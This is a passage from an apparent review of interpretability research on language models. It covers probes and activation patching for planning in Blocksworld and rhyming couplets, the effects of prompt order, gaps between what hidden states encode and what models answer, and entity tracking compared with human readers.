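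Zhang and colleagues then had one model read different texts after the problem. Probe accuracy didn't rise when the text was a row of dots, a repeat of the problem, or reasoning about an unrelated problem. When the model read another model's reasoning, its probe accuracy followed that of the model that wrote it. The base model also improved when it read reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the change comes mainly from the meaning of the written tokens, and that extra computation and differences between the models contribute little.

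This agrees with the base-model result for Blocksworld and adds the meaningless-text control that was missing there. The result is less surprising for answers than for word meanings, because reasoning that gets close to the answer may state it, and a probe can then decode it. The study changed the text, not the hidden states, so it shows what makes the answer decodable but not whether the model uses it in that form.

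### What fine-tuned planners encode

A model could also learn the rules of Blocksworld in training instead of working them out from each prompt. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (June 2026), Emami, Qiang and Graf examined what such a model encodes. They trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B on plans for undisguised puzzles with three to five blocks. The versions that wrote only actions solved 97% to 100% of new puzzles of that size.

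The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes on the hidden states of the added action. By the middle layers, the probes predicted almost perfectly whether the rules allowed the action. Probes for the state of the puzzle perfectly decoded whether the hand was empty, but not which block was on which.

That gap is odd, because unstacking A from B is allowed only if A is on B, so a model that can judge whether this action is allowed must have some information about the stacks. The model may look up a pair of blocks when the action names them, without keeping a list of all the pairs in a form that a linear probe can read. Emami and colleagues mention another possible cause. Most statements of the form "A is on B" are false, which leaves the probes few positive examples.

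The models' own predictions often did not reflect what the probes found. Blocksworld models trained on the shortest plans ranked every allowed next action above every forbidden one in only 9% of test plans, compared with 80% for models trained on random sequences of allowed moves. The low figure doesn't necessarily mean the models failed to use the information, since training on efficient plans favors giving a low probability to moves that are allowed but pointless.

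On puzzles with six to ten blocks, the probes for allowed actions remained accurate, but the models trained on the shortest plans solved 59% of the puzzles with six blocks and 6% of those with ten, and the models trained on random moves solved none. Representing which moves are allowed is evidently not enough to find a plan. Emami and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states, and they say it is unclear whether the models use these representations to plan.

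## The planned rhyme word in a couplet

Rhyming couplets allow a simpler test of planning than Blocksworld. A model given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" has to write a second line that makes sense and rhymes with it. The first line sets the rhyme sound, but the model only has to produce the rhyme several words later, at a place the experimenter knows in advance.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write the rhyming line. It could improvise, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing a rhyme word such as "rabbit" in advance and then words that lead up to it. Both can produce the same couplet, so the finished text doesn't show which one the model used.

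The end of the first line is a good place to look for a planned rhyme, because causal attention prevents the hidden states there from depending on the second line. Any trace of the coming rhyme word must therefore come from what the model has already computed. If an experimenter replaces that trace with one for a different word, a model that plans should change both its rhyme and the words leading up to it.

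*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes both effects in its definition of planning. A model plans if it has a representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning) and also causes it to write a context in which that word or concept fits (backward planning). Decoding a future word is not enough to show planning, because the continuation of a sequence such as 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable even if the model plans nothing.

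Rhyme may be an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for similar testbeds in code and cooking and found none. It suggests that models have dedicated features for rhyme sounds because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. The models may plan in other domains too, but in a form this method can't locate.

### A chosen word in two Claude models

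In the March 2025 study that traced the step from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

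In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* added an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The Jacobian lens listed "fight" at the start of this line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the hidden states changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light".

"Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", and "rabbit" rhymes with "habit", so each swap changed the model's choice of word without changing the rhyme it needed. This makes the Claude results better evidence that the model plans a specific word than experiments that only change which sound the model rhymes with.

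The evidence is thin. Both studies give only a few examples, from models that outsiders can't examine. The researchers made the "light" swap at every token, including those of the second line, so the result doesn't show that the choice at the line break was what mattered. The only reported change before the rhyme word was one word earlier, where "coming" became "morning".

### What probes find at the line break

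Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each model write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the last word of the model's line from a hidden state at the end of the first line.

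As a control, the researchers trained probes to predict later words in general text. Accuracy fell with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency in any layer of the three models shown. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but the couplet probes predicted it far more accurately than the control probes predicted words at that distance. In the largest model of each family, the couplet probes were also more accurate at the line break than at the tokens of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme.

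The advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The control shows that models don't carry information about words eight tokens ahead in every kind of text, but not that they have chosen a rhyme. In a couplet, the last word of the first line narrows down the last word of the second. A probe could therefore learn to guess "night" even if attention merely copies information about "fright" to the line break. Ma and Rui raise the same concern, which is why they turned to activation patching.

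### Patching in a different rhyme

One of Ma and Rui's five pairs of prompts has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" in one version and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" in the other. Both continue with "and hoped that". If a patch from the "fear" version makes the model complete the "fright" version with "someone would appear", the model has used the rhyme information in the patched state. Ma and Rui patched either the last word of the first line or the line break, and generated 20 continuations for each pair.

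The table shows how often the new line rhymed with the other prompt's word when they patched all layers at once.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which patching the line break had a clear effect. In the other 13 models, the rate there was never above 7%. A probe could read rhyme information at the line break in the large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but they don't seem to use it in this task, since changing it made almost no difference to what they wrote.

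Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. The last word mattered in the early layers, but around layer 30 its influence dropped sharply as the line break's influence rose. At layer 33, patching the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs (the 95% interval is 48% to 78%), but steering vectors built from many more lines showed the same shift.

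Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, chosen because they attend most strongly from the line break to the last word. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced and stored the five heads' outputs at the line break. When they put those outputs into an otherwise normal run, the model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing the whole hidden state at the line break had produced it 63% of the time, so the five heads reproduced about 90% of that effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

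In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to the line break, and the model still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well. Blocking the last word instead gave a similar result, but blocking both made the model fail. Changing the hidden state at the line break is therefore enough to redirect the rhyme, but the model can rhyme without that state. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses that state in ordinary runs or only responds when an experimenter changes it.

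Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with steering and also found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't include. Size alone can't explain the pattern, since a model with 9 billion parameters shows the effect and one with 70 billion doesn't. Differences in tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma models, including the small Gemma-3 models, treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens, unlike Qwen3 and Llama-3, but patching the line break in the small Gemma-3 models did nothing.

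### Whether the line is built to fit

Ma and Rui's patching experiment measures only the final rhyme, and its prompts fix the first three words of the second line, so it tests forward planning but provides little evidence about backward planning. Maar and colleagues tested both by steering each model at the end of the first line, using the average difference between lines with one rhyme sound and lines with another. After a line ending in "bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

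To check whether such lines prepare for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, there is nothing to rhyme with, so if the model still tends to produce the intended sound, the rest of the second line must make that sound more likely. All 23 models produced the intended sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as normal lines led to theirs.

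Shared subject matter could explain part of this. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" more likely whether or not the model planned it. The steering vectors could also carry some of this meaning, although Maar and colleagues tried to vary the words they averaged over.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The middle of the second line also changed, but this did not help the models reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced that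 rhyme about as often after the original line as after the changed one.

Maar and colleagues remove the first line and measure which rhyme the remaining words suggest, whereas Hanna and Ameisen keep that line and continue steering. Strong steering could hide a small contribution from the wording. For these Qwen3 models, a weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme would fit both results better than a fully planned line.

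### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning in a task that requires very little planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In other prompts, it chooses between "is" and "are" before a number, or between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" before a noun.

Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The researchers found features for the coming word, such as "accountant", in the 14-billion-parameter model and in weaker ones. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. There was almost no effect on "a", the more common article,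 which a model can often get right by default. Results were also positive for "is" and "are", but weaker for Spanish.

These features meet both parts of the definition, because they represent a word the model hasn't written yet and change the word before it. Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect in all 23 models they studied. Steering a model at the end of a question away from an answer like "elephant" and towards "whale" also shifted the article before the answer from "an" to "a".

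Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* largely agrees with Ma and Rui on Qwen3 couplets. Ma and Rui found that, in every layer, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen found that the model usually starts the second line with little planning and retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line when the second is nearly finished. "Scale" in their title refers mainly to short-range planning within one model family, so it does not conflict with Ma and Rui's finding that only one of their 14 models used the line break.

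### Choosing late or storing the rhyme elsewhere

This suggests how models can rhyme even when patching the line break has no effect. They don't need to store the rhyme requirement at the line break, because they can attend to the last word of the first line while writing the second. Patching or steering that word changes the rhyme in nearly all the models, which shows that they use the word but not that they have already chosen a rhyme, since changing the hidden state of "fright" to that of "fear" is close to changing the prompt.

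A model can keep the rhyme requirement in one place and choose the word later. In Qwen3, features that represent the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the first line, and the rhyme sound then influences its next words. Sometimes this happens early enough to influence a short phrase leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night", but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

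Even Gemma 2 9B, where steering the line break works, seems to use the rhyme information mostly near the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but contribute much only at certain points, usually late. In four couplets, copying just these two heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the next word. The model could still store the rhyme early, even if it uses it late.

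### How much output remains

A model that retrieves its rhyme near the end of a line needs some estimate of how close the end is. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar estimate in whole answers in *How Much is Left?* They trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven sets of tasks.

The probes could estimate an answer's length before the model started writing it. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM8K math problems, the average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. A simple predictor that used only the wording and length of the prompt achieved about half of this improvement. As the model wrote, probes applied to each new hidden state usually did better than counting down from the first estimate, so the hidden states contain updated information about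 the length.

In Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", as it does when it starts to correct itself. At comparable points without the word, the estimate fell by about one token. The model may have represented internally that more work was coming, or the probe may just have learned to associate "Wait" with long answers.

Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The average GSM8K answer shrank from 227 tokens to 155 or grew to 283, depending on the sign and strength of the added direction. This worked consistently in only one of the three layers they tried, and they didn't compare it with random directions. Adding the direction can change the answer's length, but they say they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate when it writes normally, so they avoid the word "plan". Patching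 in the state from an answer with more left to write, or removing the estimate from ordinary runs, would test this.

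## What is encoded and what is answered about a text

When a model writes a couplet, the second line can draw on the first, but not the reverse. The same restriction applies to the parts of a prompt that contains a passage, a question about it and a list of possible answers. The person writing the prompt chooses the order of these parts.

Suppose a passage says that a ferry leaves at nine on weekdays and at ten on Sundays. The question is when it leaves on Sunday, and the options are nine and ten. If the passage comes first, its hidden states can't reflect the question. The options' tokens can draw on both the passage and the question, so the hidden state of the option "ten" can reflect that this is the Sunday time. If the passage comes last, the hidden state of the option "ten" is the same for every timetable, but the passage's tokens can draw on the question and options, so their hidden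 states can reflect that the question is about Sunday.

### Passage first or passage last

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) found that models answered reading questions less accurately when the passage came after the question than when it came first. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of reading questions, each with four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which is about what the models scored with no passage at all. One might expect the reverse, since a person who has seen the question knows what to look for in the passage.

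Forgetting the options does not seem to explain the accuracy gap, because the models could repeat them exactly 94.7% of the time when the passage came last, slightly more often than when it came first. Unfamiliarity with prompts that end with the passage is probably not the main cause either. The gap was about the same in post-trained models (14.1 points) as in base models (14.7), and five solved examples in the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. This doesn't fully rule out unfamiliarity, because the text that base models learn from may also put passages before questions.

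Ok and Lee attribute the gap to causal attention. They express the restriction for prompts with the passage last as:

I(h_O; C | Q, O) = 0

Here h_O stands for the options' hidden states, C for the passage, Q for the question and O for the options. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Once the question and options are fixed, the options' hidden states contain no information about the passage.

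This follows from how the model works and needs no experiment, but that doesn't establish that it explains the lower accuracy. Ok and Lee acknowledge that the formula limits the options' hidden states, not the final answer, because the last token can still draw on everything. They argue that the model has to do all its comparing at that last token, in a single step. But the passage also comes after the options, so the model could mark "ten on Sundays" as a match for the second option while processing the passage. The models therefore fail at something that causal attention allows.

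Three interventions test the explanation:

| Intervention | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first, with the options' attention to it blocked | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last, with the options' hidden states patched in from the other order | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 54.5% | 62.8% |

The two improvements are good evidence that encoding the options without the passage is part of the problem. The blocking result is harder to interpret. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 60.9% with blocking but 86.9% with the passage last, although the options are encoded without the passage in both cases. Blocking must therefore also lower accuracy in some other way, perhaps because no such gap occurred in the models' training.

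Writing out a chain of thought reduced the average gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but accuracy was also lower in both, partly because Ok and Lee had to score these answers differently. The result is clearer for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. A chain of thought reduced that gap to 2 points.

Models that read in both directions should have no gap. BERT and similar models had a gap of only 0.02 points, but they apparently scored close to chance, and guessing works equally badly in any order. Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before it answers, is a better comparison, and its gap was 2.3 points. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can attend in both directions within a block of text, had almost no gap. FalconMamba-7B, which reads only from left to right and doesn't use attention, had a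 gap of 18.5 points.

The order also mattered when there were no answer options. Ok and Lee gave ten models a question, a passage with the answer and four similar passages without it. The models' answers overlapped more with the correct wording when the passages came before the question, by 15.1 points on a 100-point scale. Having the question available while processing the passages evidently didn't make up for whatever the models lost. In the synthetic word problems of Ye and colleagues, by contrast, the probe for necessary quantities did better when the question came first, so a model may be able to learn to benefit from that order.

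### Human or AI: a judgement in two stages

Even when the passage comes first, a model may answer wrongly while a probe can decode the right answer from its hidden states. The probe may rely on information that the model cannot use, or the model may only have trouble with the form of the answer, so the probe's success does not by itself show that the model has knowledge missing from its answers.

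*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates encoding, which turns a text into hidden states, from readout, which turns those states into an answer. The main task is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock used 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, and compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

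The score, d′, depends on how often the model prefers the answer "AI" more strongly for a randomly chosen AI text than for a randomly chosen human text. If this happens 50% of the time, d′ is 0. At 76% it is 1, and at 24% it is −1. A general tendency to answer "human" shifts the preference equally for all texts and leaves d′ unchanged. A negative score therefore means that the model tends to prefer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts.

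| d′ | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers of post-trained models | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

With identical prompts, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. The effect depended on the prompt's wording, and d′ fell with all three versions in only eight of the 18 comparisons. Post-training also changed how strongly models responded to the stated share of AI texts. If a prompt raises that share from 20% to 80%, an ideal reasoner would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. Base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93.

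Laubrock's controls rule out some shortcuts. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, and the tests kept all texts derived from the same original together, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. But classifiers that used only word frequencies matched or outperformed the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. The hidden states may just preserve the wording, without any judgement about who wrote the text.

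The probes also had an advantage over the models, because Laubrock trained them on labelled texts of the same kind. Probes trained on newspaper segments ranked the chats the wrong way round in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with a d′ of about −0.5. A feature that marks AI text in one collection can mark human text in another, and the models were not told which applied. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, d′ on the chats rose reliably in eight of 11 tests. The gap between probes and answers is therefore weak evidence that the models had internally identified who wrote the texts but did not use this in their answers.

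### What post-training changes

To find out which stage post-training affects, Laubrock trained probes on a base model and tested them on its post-trained version, and vice versa. On the tokens of the text, switching models lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token, where the answer forms, it lowered d′ by between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. Many of the probes on the text already had the highest possible score, though, so their scores might not reflect small changes.

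Patching between versions of a model gives more direct evidence. On the textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, lowered the d′ of the open model Apertus from 0.43 to −0.04. Replacing the fine-tuned model's hidden states at layer 16 of 32 with those of the base model changed d′ little when done for the text (−0.11), but restored it when done for the tokens after the text (0.41). In lower layers, the states for the text accounted for part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2, the other model tested.

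Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. Its d′ was 2.18 on the newspaper segments, 1.39 on the textbook summaries and −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, all three scores were between −0.21 and 0.03. On the chats, the answers of the model trained on correct labels correlated more strongly with a news probe from the base model (rank correlation 0.68) than with classifiers based on words (0.32) or letter sequences (0.43). A little training can evidently make a model's answers depend on information that was already decodable, even on texts where that information is misleading.

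Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones in every base model, but the models' own answers had a d′ of 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the maximum of 4.54 in Apertus. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

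Laubrock takes the perfect probes as evidence that the base models combine the fact with the negation. But every statement in this set contains "not", so it is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together. A probe could detect whether they belong together and learn to reverse the answer, without the model having combined the fact with the negation. This is consistent with another result from the two base models, where probes trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones the wrong way round. After fine-tuning, the probes ranked them correctly, so fine-tuning may have created the representation of truth that the base models lacked.

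Patching also suggests that fine-tuning changed the encoding, at least in OLMo 2. Copying only the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same kind of patch transferred at most 23% at any layer, and the tokens after the statement carried most of the change.

In a steering test, Laubrock pushed the last token's hidden state along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. This moved the answer the right way in both fine-tuned models, and more than control directions did, but had no clear effect in the base models. Laubrock treats the test only as a consistency check, because in the fine-tuned models this direction is almost the same as the one along which the answers vary.

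The title's claim that post-training changes how models "read out what they represent" fits the authorship results better than the negation results. In every model traced, the change by the middle layers was mainly in the tokens after the text, but by then those tokens had already drawn on the text's states in earlier layers.

### Stories that contradict themselves

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models detect conflicts in a story that need explaining. It uses 25 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair contain the same target sentence, such as one in which Mary orders a cheeseburger, but only one contains an earlier detail that conflicts with it, such as Mary being a vegetarian.

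In six Llama and Qwen models, probes separated coherent from incoherent stories with 80% to 96% accuracy at the end of the target sentence and 60% to 82% at the end of the story. The models' own coherence judgements were 52% to 77% accurate. On a seven-point scale, Llama 3.1 70B rated coherent stories 6.47 on average and incoherent ones 4.61, while Qwen2.5 7B rated them 6.63 and 6.61. The two reasoning models did not do consistently better, and sometimes described harmless details as contradictions.

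Both versions of a pair were always in the same part of the data, training or test, which kept the probes from relying on the topic. The researchers also asked for ratings with 30 variations of the prompt, so a single awkward wording can't explain the low scores. They don't report results for probes trained on shuffled labels, which would have been a useful check with only 50 stories.

The researchers suggest that the probes may detect unexpectedness rather than incoherence. All six models assigned the target sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version, but a coherent story can also contain surprises. The probes also had an advantage because they read the hidden state exactly where the conflict occurs, while the models had to locate the conflict themselves.

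Probes usually did better when an event clashed with its setting, such as rain in a desert, than when a character's action clashed with their traits. Human readers took about equally long over the target sentences of both kinds, 1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds on average, so de Langis and colleagues see no such difference in people. However, they did not compare how much each kind of conflict slowed readers, which the comparison with models requires.

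### When only yes or no fails

The answer format alone can create a gap between what a model encodes and what it answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied questions whose prompts contradict common sense, such as one describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 questions, probes recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

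But when Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two labelled arrows, one from cause to effect and one the other way, it was right 98.8% of the time. The model could therefore express the causal direction, and testing it only with yes-or-no questions would have greatly underestimated this ability. Changing the answer words to "true" and "false" did not help.

Ding and Zhang trained their probes only on questions that agree with common sense, then tested them on questions that don't. Probes trained with shuffled labels did clearly worse. They acknowledge that the labels were partly tied to the form of the question, because each pair of prompts asked about the same two things in opposite orders. A more careful test avoided this with six kinds of controlled question, and in Qwen2.5-14B both the probes and the model's yes-or-no answers got every one right. This test therefore supports the claim that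 models encode causal direction, but it doesn't reproduce the gap between what a model encodes and what it answers.

Interventions on Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed results. In 30 pairs of prompts with opposite causal directions, removing the direction the researchers had found in the hidden state erased 96.3% of the difference between the model's next-word predictions. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting the hidden state along the direction they had found hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. Replacing the whole state with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This replacement was at layer 27, close to the output, so it may have transferred the other question's answer rather than a causal relation.

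### Decodability and steering during training

If post-training can connect information to an answer, pretraining may do so too. Researchers can test this on Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points, from training step 1,000 to 143,000.

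A probe could separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly in every model from training step 1,000 onward, scoring at least 0.99 where chance is 0.5. The models' own answers improved much more slowly, rising from 0.52 to 0.91 in the largest model. Compared with steering along random directions of the same length, steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answers the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000.

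Xun calls this a lag, but steering had no detectable effect even at the end of training, so the results don't show decodable information becoming effective later. The model may not use the direction that best separates two kinds of prompt. The early backfires could instead have come from the size of the push. At step 1,000, the largest model's hidden states typically had a component of only 0.038 along the probe's direction, while the standard push had a length of 1, about 26 times as large. A push of that size could easily produce an unnatural hidden state.

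The tasks were narrow contrasts in answer format, and a model at step 1,000 has learned very little, so the probes' early success may mean only that they detected the property almost directly from the prompt's wording. A control with untrained models would help test this. Xun's replication with two OLMo 2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a link that the prompt itself establishes between elements becomes decodable more slowly. In the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, probes decoded the link better as training went on. In the 160 and 410 million parameter models, probes did no better at the end of training than guessing among six possibilities. Some properties therefore become decodable earlier than others, and those that the model has to work out from the prompt may take longest.

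Improving a model's last step may not be enough to make its answers match what its hidden states encode. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied how Pythia's last step, which converts hidden states into word scores, develops during training. On number comparisons and on verb agreement across a relative clause, a gap remained with every version of this step that the paper tested.

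## Models and human readers on stories with moving objects

The story in which a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger tests whether a model detects a conflict between two sentences. Other questions ask for a fact that no sentence states. Suppose a chest contains only an old key, and you pick up the key. A reader knows that the chest is now empty. Working this out takes more than remembering the wording, because the only sentence about the chest places the key inside it. The reader needs an account of the situation and has to update it when the key moves, so such questions test for a situation model. Researchers call this ability entity tracking.

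### Beakers and boxes

The chest example comes from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied BART and T5, which process the whole input in both directions before generating text. One set of texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix. A linear probe predicted a beaker's final contents from the hidden states of the words that first described that beaker, with 75.0% accuracy in BART and 75.5% in T5. In a model with causal attention, those hidden states couldn't reflect the later changes.

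Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They took two texts with the same beginning. One text then described emptying the first beaker, and the other described emptying the second. They copied the hidden states for the second beaker from the text where it was emptied into the other text, so that both beakers should count as empty. After this patch, 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote made sense if both were empty, compared with 37.9% without it.

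*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) found a flaw in the probing result. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers in the test still had their original contents. Another 24.9% had lost all their liquid, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right in 86.8% of these trivial cases, but in only 3.1% of the rest. The patching experiment also involved only emptied beakers, so it shows that T5 uses information about which beakers are empty, but not that it can follow a liquid through several changes. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis that judged models by their predictions, had also reported results contrary to those of Li and colleagues.

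Kim and Schuster designed a harder test. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to 12 changes, such as "Move the book into Box 2". The model has to complete "Box 2 contains" with exactly the right objects. No instruction empties a box without naming its contents, so the model has to combine the initial description with the changes.

OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. A GPT-3.5 model did better, and was still completely right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to the same box. All the GPT-3.5 models, including one not trained on human feedback, did better than the GPT-3 models. Kim and Schuster therefore credited the large amount of computer code in GPT-3.5's training data, and speculated that code teaches a model to track the values of variables. OpenAI had published little about these models, so other differences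 could have contributed.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) made a more controlled comparison between base models and the same models after further training on code. It found that a model with 13 billion parameters tracked entities reliably after 500 billion additional tokens of code, while a model with 7 billion parameters did so only after 2 trillion.

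### Stories that people can follow

Kim and Schuster acknowledged that few people could keep seven boxes in memory, and neither study of the boxes tested people. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates short, readable stories. In one, Anna tidies her room and puts a postcard in the box. She moves a scarf from the basket to the drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch in the box. The question is where one of the objects is now.

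The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first level, one object goes into one place, and at the second it moves once more. The third level has two objects and three places, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each. The 48 human participants answered questions at the first four levels. They had up to 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to read and answer the question, which left little time to take notes or ask a chatbot.

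Participants were right 75.3% of the time when they had to recall the place themselves and 79.3% of the time when they chose between two answers, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell from the first level to the fourth, from 87.2% to 65.0% in recall and from 89.0% to 76.0% in forced choice. These averages may be somewhat high because Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, leaving 41 participants for recall and 43 for forced choice.

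More complex stories also tend to be longer, so people might have forgotten what they read first. To check this, the researchers varied which object they asked about within stories of the same complexity level. An object's position in the story had no significant effect, while each additional level reduced the odds of a right answer by about 41%. Forgetting the early parts of a story is therefore an unlikely explanation for the errors. The test doesn't fully separate complexity from length, though, because the researchers did not compare stories of different lengths at the same level.

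### The same stories put to models

Where human readers made a forced choice, models were scored on the probabilities they gave to two continuations of a story. For example, after a story in which Dora moves a watch to the basket, one continuation has her pick it up from the basket and the other has her pick it up from the bag. The model is right if it gives the first continuation a higher probability.

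Accuracy in the Pythia models rose steadily with size, from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. The model with 410 million parameters matched the human participants, though it is less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that had succeeded with the boxes. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level, including the fifth. Smaller models did worse on more complex stories, as people do.

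To test whether models were relying on what usually goes where, such as keys in drawers, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with made-up words, such as "kel" for "key", or with things that nobody could put in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, even though the models gave the stories with made-up words a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower. Familiar pairings of objects and places therefore can't explain the scores.

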